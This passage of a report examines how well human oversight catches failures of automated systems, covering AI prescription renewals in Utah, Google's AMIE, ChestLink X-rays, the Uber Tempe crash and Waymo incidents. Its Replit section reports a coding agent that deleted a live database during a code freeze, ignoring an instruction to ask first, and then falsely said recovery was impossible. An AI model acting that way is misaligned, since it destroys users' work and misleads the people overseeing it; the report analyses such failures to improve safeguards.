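The physicians also relied on the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. The AI asks patients about side effects, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests, and it checks a prescription database for a newer prescription. But researchers writing in JAMA Internal Medicine, quoted by Nonalgorithmic, found no public evidence that it can access patients' laboratory results or physicians' notes. If a patient forgets to mention a worrying kidney test, the AI and the physician will probably both miss the problem. This is the positive covariance in Strigini and colleagues' model, and more careful reading by the physician wouldn't remove it. In May, the state considered requiring access to patients'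 existing records, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Access would help the physicians catch errors and help the AI avoid them.

Another problem is that Doctronic may change the software during the pilot. Adam Oskowitz, one of its chief executives, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since physicians considered 31% of its referrals overcautious. The state says it is in no rush for that. Tuning would lower the AI's threshold for approval, so it would probably approve more bad renewals along with the good ones. The renewals that physicians had already checked would then have come from an older, more cautious version.

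In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). It is unclear how many renewals physicians will review in the phase before that. The agreement requires them to review all renewals for the next 1,000 patients after the software issues them, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check only 10%. If the reviews found no errors, the upper bound on the error rate would be 0.3% with 1,000 reviews and 3% with 100. The choice could set a precedent, because Utah's program now includes pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

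### A physician watching every conversation

Google's AMIE is a chatbot that interviews patients about their symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes its use at a primary care practice in Boston between April and November 2025. One hundred patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. One of seven trained physicians watched each conversation live through a shared screen and spoke to the patient afterward to correct any mistakes.

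The supervisors had to stop a conversation if someone was at risk of immediate harm, if AMIE seriously distressed the patient, if they saw potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. They didn't stop any conversations, but they did make remarks to three patients. One remark was to rule out a possible emergency, and another was to explain when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had said that a past operation was still to come.

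The supervisors stopped none of the 100 conversations, so by the rule of three, the rate of conversations they would judge to need stopping is probably below 3%. That is useful for a first trial but weak evidence for a clinic with thousands of patients. The practice also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Two patients who should have been excluded still reached the chat with AMIE because the reasons recorded for their appointments didn't match what they wanted to discuss, which will also happen in ordinary use.

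The supervisors stopped no conversations, but AMIE's list of possible diagnoses lacked the final diagnosis in 10 of the 98 cases that physicians could assess when they reviewed the patients' charts eight weeks later. The supervisors' job didn't include stopping a conversation over an incomplete list, and they couldn't have known most of the final diagnoses at the time. Their catch rate for dangerous conversations is unknown because none is known to have occurred.

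Supervisors were well placed to catch a failure. They watched one conversation at a time, had explicit rules for when to step in, and had more time to react in a written chat than they would in a car. But a clinic that assigned a physician to every chat would save little physician time.

The physicians who saw the patients at their appointments were a further safeguard. They received the transcript and a summary beforehand, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned (27%), they reported having had no chance to review either. In those cases, they could neither have corrected AMIE's errors nor been misled by AMIE. Counting all 100 patients as having had a physician review AMIE's work would therefore overstate how much review took place.

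### What a silent trial can measure

The Boston study also had a silent component, in which AMIE wrote a plan for each patient's tests, treatment and follow-up that neither the patient nor the treating physician saw. Other physicians compared these plans with the treating physicians' own, without being told which were which. They found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness but rated the treating physicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. Google therefore learned about this weakness before any of AMIE's plans could affect a patient's care.

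With only 98 patients, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in safety. The treating physicians had received AMIE's list of diagnoses, and the transcript sometimes included suggested next steps, so AMIE may have influenced the plans its own were compared with.

A fully silent trial avoids this influence. It can also change a rollout. In the hydronephrosis trial, the team corrected a failing model while its output was still hidden from staff.

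Silent trials can also give a first estimate of the catch rate. Suppose the software is wrong in 40 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians who never see its output reach the right decision in 30 of those 40. If seeing the output didn't influence them, they would catch 75% of its errors. In practice they would probably catch fewer, since seeing wrong predictions made clinicians less accurate in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment. The figure from a silent trial is therefore a likely upper limit, and hospitals should measure again once staff can see the output.

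### Mammography trials of readers and AI together

Once readers can see the AI's output, researchers usually measure how well the readers and the AI perform together. The large mammography studies MASAI and PRAIM tested whole arrangements of AI and human readers this way. Their detection rates can show whether an arrangement finds more cancers than ordinary screening, but not how many of the AI's misses the readers catch.

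Suppose two screening programs, one in Leeds and one in York, each find 90 of every 100 cancers, and the readers in both act on every cancer the AI marks. In Leeds, the AI marks 80 and the readers find 10 of the 20 it missed, a catch rate of 50%. In York, the AI marks 90 and the readers find none of the other 10, a catch rate of zero. Removing the readers would lower detection to 80 in Leeds and leave it at 90 in York.

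The combined result is enough for a health service that wants to adopt the same arrangement, but a service that wants to remove a reader also needs to know which cancers the AI missed and what the reader did in each case. Collecting that information takes long follow-up, because a cancer that both the AI and the reader miss may not be found until the patient develops symptoms.

### Chest X-rays without a radiologist

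ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, has already replaced the human reader for some chest X-rays. It reports on those it classifies as normal with high confidence and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification for this use in 2022, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*.

Oxipit begins the rollout by running the program on a clinic's past X-rays, sometimes a couple of years' worth, to estimate how many it could report alone. The company also examines possible misses case by case. This audit takes between three weeks and three months. The clinic then uses the program under supervision, with radiologists checking its reports, before moving to autonomous use.

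Researchers in Finland did an audit of this kind on 9,579 primary care X-rays, 4,644 of which readers agreed were normal. According to Oxipit, ChestLink flagged 99.8% of the abnormal images and cleared 36.4% of the normal ones. It must therefore have cleared about 1,700 images, about ten of which showed an abnormality, an error rate of roughly 0.6%. This rate matters more than the 99.8% for deciding whether to remove the radiologist, because no radiologist would see the cleared images.

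None of the missed abnormalities was critical. With about 1,700 cleared images, by the rule of three, the upper limit is one critical miss in every 570. Kaunas City Polyclinic in Lithuania takes about 110,000 chest X-rays a year and uses ChestLink for preventive checkups, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*. If the program cleared 20,000 of those images, there could be up to 35 critical misses a year at that rate. The true number is probably far lower, since most people at a routine checkup are healthy, but the Finnish audit is too small to prove it.

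The supervised stage was much larger. Before certification, radiologists at several pilot sites supervised ChestLink for more than a year, on over 500,000 X-rays, according to HospiMedica's *First Autonomous AI Medical Imaging Application Reads Chest X-Rays without Radiologist Involvement*. Whether this is stronger evidence than an audit of fewer than 10,000 depends on how well the radiologists checked.

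At the Finnish error rate, a radiologist checking only cleared images would find an abnormality in about one of every 170. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of the evidence, warns that radiologists may miss more abnormalities when they spend most of their time on normal images. It gives the usual share of abnormal chest X-rays as 1% to 20%, so abnormalities would be even rarer among the cleared images. If the pilot sites resembled the Finnish clinics, ChestLink cleared about 88,000 images there, roughly 500 of them wrongly. If radiologists overlooked most of those 500, the pilot records would show very few errors.

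Supervised use would provide better evidence if radiologists read all the images without knowing which ones the AI had cleared. They would then have no reason to read the cleared images less carefully.

The radiologist's own accuracy matters too. Diagnostic Imaging's *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports* describes a study of 1,529 patients in which ChestLink identified 99.1% of abnormal X-rays, nearly 27 percentage points more than the radiologists' reports did. A program that sensitive could be safer alone than a radiologist alone, but a radiologist might still catch some of its misses, and the study didn't test the two together. According to RSNA's *AI Accurately Identifies Normal and Abnormal Chest X-Rays*, the researchers suggested that the next step could be a larger study of the program in live use, with radiologists still reviewing its reports.

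Smith, Naunton Morgan and colleagues (2023), in *Real-World Performance of Autonomously Reporting Normal Chest Radiographs in NHS Trusts*, studied another program that picks out normal chest X-rays. Despite the paper's title, the two hospital trusts in England were using the program as decision support, with a person still involved. Smith and colleagues argue that removing 20% of X-rays from the reporting workload would free staff for other work.

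### Noticing a decline after launch

An AI that was safe at launch can become less safe when the patients, equipment or software change. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, a British article on whether to remove the radiologist, calls for robust surveillance after launch partly for this reason. People notice some kinds of decline sooner than others.

Staff notice some problems without any monitoring system. Halfway through the Boston study, AMIE became slow because of a shortage of computing power. The researchers switched its underlying model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting only a slight drop in performance. If the new model had been somewhat worse at diagnosis, the supervisors would probably not have noticed during the chats, and the chart reviews came eight weeks later. The change also weakens the safety result, because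 50 conversations without a stop only limit the new version's stop rate to 6%, unless the earlier 50 also count as evidence about it.

In the final phase of Utah's plan, physicians review a sample of renewals. Suppose, with invented figures, that the software issues 1,000 renewals a month, and physicians review 5% of them and recognize half of the bad ones they see. If the share of bad renewals triples from 1% to 3%, the number physicians flag will rise from about three a year to nine. If the state investigates after seven flags in a year, it has about an 80% chance of noticing the change within a year, and about a 3% chance of a false alarm in a year when nothing has changed. In the year after the change, the software would issue 360 bad renewals instead of 120.

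Pharmacists could notice errors sooner, because they see every renewal before the patient gets the medicine. The agreement requires Doctronic to tell them which renewals come from the AI, and they can refer any of these to a physician. From the second phase on, the company must also track how often pharmacists and patients ask for a physician. A sudden rise in these requests would be an early warning, though it could also mean pharmacists had become more suspicious. A steady rate could hide a rise in errors, since pharmacists may check less carefully as they get used to the system. They may also lack the same laboratory results as the AI and the reviewing physicians.

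Doctronic's proposal includes a second language model that reviews every conversation. This avoids the delays of sampling, but the second model has some of the same limits as the first. If a patient leaves something out of the conversation, neither model will have that information.

AI can also serve as a fallback for people. In 2021, two primary care centers in Lithuania used another Oxipit program to compare nearly 50,000 chest X-rays with the radiologists' reports. According to Imaging Technology News, it identified 190 clinically relevant findings that the radiologists had missed, including 82 nodules that might have been early lung cancers. A radiologist at Oxipit confirmed each finding before the company alerted the radiologist who had written the report. The share of missed findings that the program caught is unknown, because the comparison couldn't detect those that both the program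 and the radiologist had missed.

Oxipit describes a clinic that uses this kind of check alongside autonomous reporting. The check looks for disagreements between the AI and a radiologist, so it can't monitor the X-rays that the AI reports alone. To monitor those, radiologists would have to keep reading random samples of them. At the error rate in the Finnish audit, a sample of 1,000 cleared images would contain about six errors. A sample of that size would be enough to reveal a severalfold rise in the rate, provided the radiologists caught most of the errors.

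## Investigations of failures that a person did not stop

Investigators of a single failure can often find out why a person missed it, because they can compare the machine's logs with what the person was looking at and doing. Records of a whole deployment rarely show why a person missed a particular failure.

### A distracted driver in Tempe

On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The following times come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

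| Seconds before impact | The car | The safety driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down toward a phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Comes out of a curve; predicts that she will move along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an imminent collision; holds back braking | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back braking | Looks up |
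| 0.2 | Sounds an alert; plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Moving at 39 mph | Begins to steer |

The software tracked the woman for more than four seconds before it detected the danger. It kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. Uber hadn't designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

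Once the software detected the danger, it delayed hard braking for one second. Uber had added the delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently and to give the driver time to take over, but the car gave no warning when the delay began. After that second, the software could no longer prevent the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had programmed it not to brake hard merely to reduce the force of an impact.

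The driver could have seen the woman. NTSB investigators found that the street lighting was good enough and nothing blocked the view. They estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to start responding, depending on whether the driver noticed her during the curve or only after it. In Zhang and colleagues' review, drivers who got no takeover request needed 2.4 seconds on average. An attentive driver would therefore probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe, as the investigators concluded.

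The actual driver had about one second to react. Video from inside the car showed the driver looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds. According to phone records, a television show was streaming throughout the trip.

The NTSB calls the driver's long distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". Inexperience doesn't explain it, because the driver had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode, and Uber's three-week training included practice on a closed course with motorized dummies as pedestrians. Tiredness or a decline in vigilance during the shift doesn't explain it either, because the show on the driver's phone started about three minutes before the car reached a public road. Months of uneventful driving may still have made the phone seem harmless.

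According to the official finding, the probable cause was that the driver, distracted by the phone, failed to monitor the road and the car. Uber's weak risk assessment, poor oversight of drivers and lack of measures against complacency contributed. So did Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs. All six resulting recommendations were addressed to organizations.

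Uber could have discovered the phone use. A camera recorded every driver, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule in the 11 months to February 2018. Uber fired nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this driver's videos. The driver had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

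This failure would have been much easier to detect than those in Victor and colleagues' experiments, where drivers looked straight at the obstacle and still hit it. After the crash, Uber installed a system that sounds a chime when a driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor.

### Safeguards Uber had already removed

Until the fall of 2017, about five months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car, one ready to take over and the other noting unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. This was a removal decision because it weakened the human fallback. Uber said that a new tablet had made the note-taking simpler and that using one person per car allowed it to run more cars. Neither reason concerned how many failures the second person caught.

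A second person in the car might not have saved the pedestrian, since someone working on a laptop might have missed her too. But NTSB investigators considered the second person a safeguard, partly because a colleague's presence reminds the driver of the job. A colleague in the next seat also makes it harder for the driver to watch television.

Uber had also disabled its modified Volvo's built-in emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians, in self-driving mode, mainly because the system's radar could interfere with Uber's own. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. With the braking system on, and even if the driver did nothing, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

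The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo had a stake in the result. But a British research center, Thatcham Research, got similar results on a test track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. Uber solved the interference problem after the crash by changing its radar's frequency.

Uber's earlier record gave little warning of the crash. Its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and in the 37 crashes and incidents Uber had recorded in self-driving mode since September 2016, no car had hit a pedestrian. By the rule of three, 50,000 trips without such a collision rule out only rates above about 1 in 17,000 trips. That limit applies to the car and driver together, and the trips include some made before Uber removed the second person.

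### A wrong answer in Austin

A driverless car can't crash because of an inattentive driver, but a person who advises the car can give a wrong answer.

On the morning of January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of a street in Austin, Texas. The bus was flashing its red lights and had extended both stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" and that a worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but didn't hit anyone.

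These findings are preliminary, and investigators haven't yet determined a probable cause or explained why the worker answered "No". The image may have been unclear, or the worker may not have looked at it long enough. Four other vehicles had already passed the bus, which could have made it look as though traffic was free to go. The car was already stationary, so the worker could have taken longer without putting anyone at risk.

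The worker was in the United States, which rules out one explanation. Senator Markey's office had worried that overseas staff may not know American road rules.

Waymo had told Markey that its cars would ignore dangerous advice. A car can do that only if it has independent evidence that the advice is wrong. In this case, the car requested help because its software was uncertain about the fact that made the advice dangerous. Rejecting bad advice may work well when a worker suggests driving into an obstacle the car detects, but it offers little protection when the worker misidentifies something that the software can't identify either.

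A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" could have led to a child's death, so Waymo could require two people to agree on a "No" to this question. A second person would help less if the image was the problem, because both people would see the same image.

Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, only the Waymo stopped first. The human drivers evidently behaved poorly at this stop, but comparing Waymo with human drivers in general would require counting how many stopped buses each group encounters, which can't be done from a single stop.

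### What the school-bus recall shows

The Austin incident was one of many. In October 2025, NHTSA, which can demand recalls, began investigating reports of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses. In the incidents behind Waymo's recall, the cars slowed or stopped for the bus and then drove on. In one Austin case, a student was crossing the street at the time, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters article.

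Waymo told the Austin school district on November 5 that software updates had resolved the issue. The district replied on November 20 that five more incidents had occurred since then and that the cars were averaging 1.5 violations a week, Quartz reports. On December 10, Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles for a repair it had already made in a software update completed on November 17. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, the company believed its cars now handled school buses better than human drivers.

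The five incidents are weak evidence about the November 17 update because most of the period they cover came before it. Later incidents are better evidence. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, the latest on January 12, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Federal investigators list another on January 14, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

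On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency says most of the incidents it identified happened after November 17, 2025. NHTSA will examine whether the recall repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not concluded that the repair failed.

Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" and had "received no citations since March", according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The post also says that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

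The update clearly didn't stop the violations, but it may have made them less frequent, even though most of them came after it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Waymo's cars passed 10 stopped buses in the 12 school weeks before the update and 15 in the 25 school weeks after it. Then 60% of the incidents came after the update, even though the weekly rate fell from 0.83 to 0.6. A larger fleet, or more reporting because of publicity, may also have raised the later count.

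The later incidents may also have more than one cause. On January 12, the car stopped and requested remote assistance, and it drove on only after a person gave it the wrong answer. Better software for detecting stop arms might have made the request unnecessary, but the remote assistance also failed. If many of the later incidents followed wrong answers, Waymo would need to change how its staff handle such requests as well as how its cars drive. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) links the January incident to the federal investigation, but the number of other incidents that involved remote staff is not public.

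Waymo's reply also has a weakness, because a car gets a citation only if someone records the violation. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, attributes the high share of reports from Austin to the enforcement cameras on its school buses, whereas reports from Atlanta depend on people seeing a violation. The period since March also includes the summer vacation. Waymo could give better evidence by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars encountered each month and how many they passed illegally.

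Koopman also disputes Waymo's comparison with human drivers. He estimates that Waymo's cars may have committed about ten times as many school-bus violations, but presents this as a rough calculation.

The school district asked Waymo to stop operating while children were getting on and off buses, and Waymo refused. Koopman points out that the company could also have put safety drivers back in its cars. Their task would have been easier than that of the driver in Tempe, because a car that stops for a bus and then starts moving again gives an attentive person time to brake. A company that has removed its human fallback can restore it for a few hours a day, in the conditions where the car has proved unreliable.

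*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo has issued two recalls covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, one because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and the other because they entered closed freeway lanes.

### No answer in San Francisco

Remote staff gave a car the wrong answer in Austin. During the San Francisco blackout of December 2025, remote staff couldn't keep up with questions about dark traffic signals, so many cars got answers late.

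The power cut affected 130,000 customers at its peak, and people filmed Waymos stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing (Bloomberg Government, *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage*, 2025). At least one city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?*, 2025).

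A car that waits for staff to answer its request is usually safer than one that proceeds without an answer, but hundreds of cars waiting at once can block streets that ambulances and fire engines need. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo eventually instructed its fleet to pull over and park so that it could return the cars to its depots in waves. Doing this earlier would probably have prevented much of the disruption, since parked cars don't need help with traffic signals. Staff who handle one car's request at a time may not notice that the whole fleet has the same problem, so someone also needs to be responsible for watching for fleet-wide problems and have the authority to act on them.

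More staff or fewer questions could have reduced the backlog, but some cars may have stopped because they lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the blackout also disabled cellular networks. A car without a connection can't get advice or receive an order to park, however many people are on duty. It is unclear how many of the stopped cars had lost contact and how many were waiting in the queue.

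In *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025), Philip Koopman said that after a blackout like San Francisco's, regulators should demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could damage power lines, phone networks and roads together, so a test that assumes working phone networks would leave out the hardest part of the problem.

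### An agent told to ask first

Software agents can do damage before anyone can respond. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. After nine days of work, he told the agent to freeze the code, meaning to make no further changes. The agent then deleted the live database, which held business contacts.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) reports Lemkin's complaint that the agent had been told not to change any code without permission. SFist (2025) describes screenshots Lemkin posted in which the agent acknowledges ignoring a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive responded publicly.

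Lemkin had no chance to prevent the deletion. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a university blog, Lemkin came back to the project and found the database gone. A permission prompt would have paused the command until someone answered. An instruction in a conversation works only if the model follows it, and evidently nothing outside the model enforced this one.

An approval prompt might not have saved the database, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a clearly dangerous command. But Lemkin had just ordered a freeze, so he would have had good reason to refuse. Replit could also have made it impossible for the agent to delete live data during a freeze, which would have protected the database even if Lemkin had approved the command by mistake.

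After the deletion, the agent also wrongly told Lemkin that the data could not be recovered. Lemkin seems to have believed this, although, as The Stack points out, Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that could also reverse database changes. Replit did recover the data. Someone who asks an agent how to repair its own mistake is relying on a system that has just proved unreliable, and should check its answer against the documentation or with the company's staff.

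The agent also wrote that it had "panicked". This is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation of its behavior without access to what caused it. No independent body has published an investigation comparable to the Tempe report, so the public account comes mostly from one user's posts and the company's response. The deletion and the recovery are well supported, but it is not known why the agent ignored its instructions.

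### Sorting the causes

The four cases show five reasons why a person failed to stop a failure:

| Reason | Where it occurred | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Tempe: the driver was watching a phone | Live monitoring of the driver; a second person |
| Too little time | Tempe: the alert came 0.2 seconds before impact | An earlier warning; automatic emergency braking |
| Wrong information | Austin: the worker answered "No". Replit: the agent said that recovery was impossible | A second check from an independent source |
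| Too few staff | San Francisco: requests arrived faster than staff could answer | Fewer questions; an early order to park |
| No working stop | Replit: nothing enforced the instruction to ask first | A technical block on deleting live data |

More than one reason can apply to the same failure. In Tempe, the driver wasn't looking, the warning came too late, and Uber had removed the second operator, who might have helped. Fixing any one of these might have prevented the crash. An investigator who stops at the first human mistake would recommend replacing the driver, which would leave the late warning and the lack of oversight in place for the next driver.

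Tempe is the only case where inattention clearly explains the failure. The worker in Austin may also have been inattentive, but nobody has established that. Greater vigilance would have helped little in San Francisco, where the staff had too many requests, and would not have helped Lemkin, who never saw the command. Companies often respond to a missed failure by telling people to be more careful, which can work only if the person had the time, the information and the means to act.

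The Replit case also shows why the catch rate is hard to measure. The rate counts only failures that a person could have stopped, and Lemkin could have stopped the deletion if the agent had prompted him for approval, but it didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent attempts 100 destructive actions and prompts the user about 40 of them, and the user refuses 30. A company that counts only the prompts would report a catch rate of 75%, although the user stopped only 30% of the destructive actions. The company should also report how many dangerous actions were never shown to a person.

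### Why failures that people caught are missing

Cases like these can show how a human fallback fails, but not how often, because investigators study crashes and violations. When a safety driver brakes in time, the only record is usually an entry in the company's log. Even if safety drivers caught 99% of dangerous failures, almost all published investigations would be about the 1% they missed.

In one of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents in Uber's records, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane. The safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. If the driver had also avoided the parked car, the event wouldn't have appeared on the list, even though the human fallback would have worked better.

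Which failures become known also depends on who records or reports them. The January incident in Austin is well documented because the bus had cameras. The five other vehicles that passed the same bus did not each become the subject of a federal investigation. Lemkin's lost database became news partly because Lemkin described the loss publicly, whereas a user who refuses a dangerous command has much less reason to post about it.

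This selection can also distort how important each cause appears. Suppose, again with invented figures, that drivers face 1,000 dangerous failures. They are distracted during 100 and miss 50 of those, and they are attentive during the other 900 and miss 45. Investigators who examined all 95 misses would find a distracted driver in 53% of them. Distraction would be very dangerous in this example, since distracted drivers miss 50% of failures and attentive drivers miss 5%. But the 53% alone can't show that, because it would suggest that distraction made no difference if drivers were distracted 53% of the time.

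To tell these possibilities apart, a company needs to know how often its drivers are distracted when nothing goes wrong. Uber could have estimated this before the crash by reviewing a random sample of the videos it was already recording. Waymo could similarly have other staff check a random sample of remote assistance answers against the full recording from the car.

Companies could also investigate some catches as thoroughly as they investigate crashes. In each case, they could find out when the driver first saw the danger, how much time was left when the driver acted, and whether anything besides the driver would have prevented harm. If many catches come with only a fraction of a second to spare, the catch rate will probably fall when the company moves to faster roads.

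## What regulators and companies require before the person is removed

Most of the written conditions for removing a human fallback count miles or cases. Few of them ask how many failures the person missed.

### California's minimum mileage

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a company's cars to drive 50,000 miles in self-driving mode with safety drivers aboard before the company can test them without a driver on public roads. Those miles must cover the range of roads and conditions where it plans to operate. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires another 50,000 miles of driverless testing before the company can offer a driverless service. For heavy trucks, each stage requires 500,000 miles, up to 400,000 of which can be driven in other states.

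A company must also test for another 25,000 miles, or 250,000 for heavy trucks, before it adds a new type of road, expands to a new area or raises its top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. An ordinary software update doesn't trigger this requirement, although it can make much of the earlier record obsolete.

A company can meet the mileage requirement however many crashes it has, because the rules set no maximum. It submits a safety case, along with its crashes, hard braking and other data from the previous year. The DMV, which can consult outside experts about the safety case, must then be satisfied that the vehicles don't pose an "unreasonable risk". The rules don't define that term, as the law firm Covington points out in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Officials can therefore reject a company that has driven enough miles but driven them badly,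 though nobody can tell in advance how bad the record would have to be.

### What 50,000 miles can rule out

Suppose a company's cars complete their first 50,000 miles without a crash. By the rule of three, the upper limit on their crash rate is 3 in 50,000 miles, or about one crash every 17,000 miles. Human drivers have one reported crash every 526,000 miles, according to RAND's figures. The clean record is therefore compatible with a crash rate about 32 times that of human drivers.

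That limit applies to the car and the safety driver together. If the driver prevents 90% of the crashes the car would otherwise have, the car alone could crash as often as once every 1,700 miles, more than 300 times the human rate. The second 50,000 miles are better evidence because nobody in the driver's seat is preventing crashes. But a driverless car that crashed ten times as often as human drivers would still have a 39% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash.

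A higher minimum would help only if it were much higher. The 500,000 miles for trucks would reduce the limit to about three times the human rate for crashes, but it would still be about 550 times the human rate for deaths. (RAND's rates cover all vehicles, so the comparison with trucks is rough.)

The requirement is more useful for finding frequent failures. If a car makes a dangerous error every 5,000 miles, it will make about ten in 50,000 miles, and the chance that it makes none is less than 1 in 20,000. A safety driver still has to notice the errors, or someone has to find them in the car's recordings.

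### What the reports would detect

California's reporting rules cover some of the failures that a mileage total leaves out. Each month, companies that test with safety drivers must report every time a driver took over because of a system failure, including the location and cause. They must do this "irrespective of the results of simulations", so a company can't leave out a takeover just because its own model predicts that nothing would have happened. The reports therefore depend less on the company's judgment, but they don't show which failures would have hurt someone. Companies may also disagree about whether a single misjudgment by otherwise working software counts as a system failure.

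Reports of hard braking can cover some failures that drivers miss, because the car records its own braking. Companies must report when the software brakes hard enough to reduce the car's speed by about 7 miles per hour or more on a road with a speed limit of at least 35. They must also report what object the software identified as the reason for braking, or that it recognized none. These reports could reveal needless braking and some close calls, but not a car that failed to brake when it should have, such as Uber's car in Tempe.

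Companies must also report their test miles each month, separately for testing with and without a driver, so the state can calculate a crash rate for each. Outsiders couldn't do this reliably for Tesla's service in Texas. Comparing the two rates would still require accounting for differences in routes and software.

The rules for remote assistance set standards for speed but not accuracy. From July 2026, companies applying for driverless permits must certify that staff will answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. The companies must also be able to direct their fleets away from an emergency within two minutes of an official's message. San Francisco's emergency staff would not have spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo if the company had met these standards.

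The rules also require companies to train and assess remote assistants on each type of request they handle, but they set no maximum error rate. The worker in Michigan who wrongly told a Waymo that a school bus had no active signals could have met every standard for speed.

### How companies should choose and train safety drivers

California requires safety drivers to have a good driving record and to complete training that includes recovering from dangerous situations. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, gives more detailed advice in *AVSC Best Practice for In-Vehicle Fallback Test Driver Selection, Training, and Oversight* (2019), which is voluntary.

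The guidance recommends interviewing applicants to find people who are interested in technology without being naively confident in it. Drivers then learn about the car's sensors and limitations, and practice on a closed course. In one exercise, instructors introduce faults or situations the car can't handle, so the driver has to intervene. Drivers must pass a written test and a closed-course assessment before they supervise a car on public roads.

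Companies could use these exercises to measure the share of failures that drivers catch, but the guidance doesn't set a minimum. The consortium also says companies should never plant faults on public roads. That is sensible, but drivers in training expect something to go wrong, so a realistic measurement would still require unannounced closed-course tests after ordinary shifts.

Several other recommendations address problems NTSB investigators found at Uber. Drivers can't use personal devices, and companies should either warn inattentive drivers immediately or regularly review recordings of their attention. The guidance also recommends at least two people in each car during early testing, but it doesn't specify what evidence a company needs before removing the second person, as Uber did before the Tempe crash.

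As a baseline, drivers should take a 15-minute break after every two hours of supervising. Two hours may be too long, since people in Greenlee and colleagues' simulator experiment became less vigilant within 40 minutes. A company could check by comparing its drivers' performance after 40 minutes and after two hours.

The consortium recognizes that supervision gets harder as the car improves. It advises companies to consider the system's maturity when they set drivers' working hours, and says that monitoring the drivers may become more important as failures become rarer. This is consistent with Koopman's model of road testing.

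### A safety case that is 93% complete

Companies also publish their own measures of readiness. The self-driving truck developer Kodiak said in September 2026 that its safety case for driverless long-haul trucks was 93% complete and that it expected to begin commercial operations by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026).

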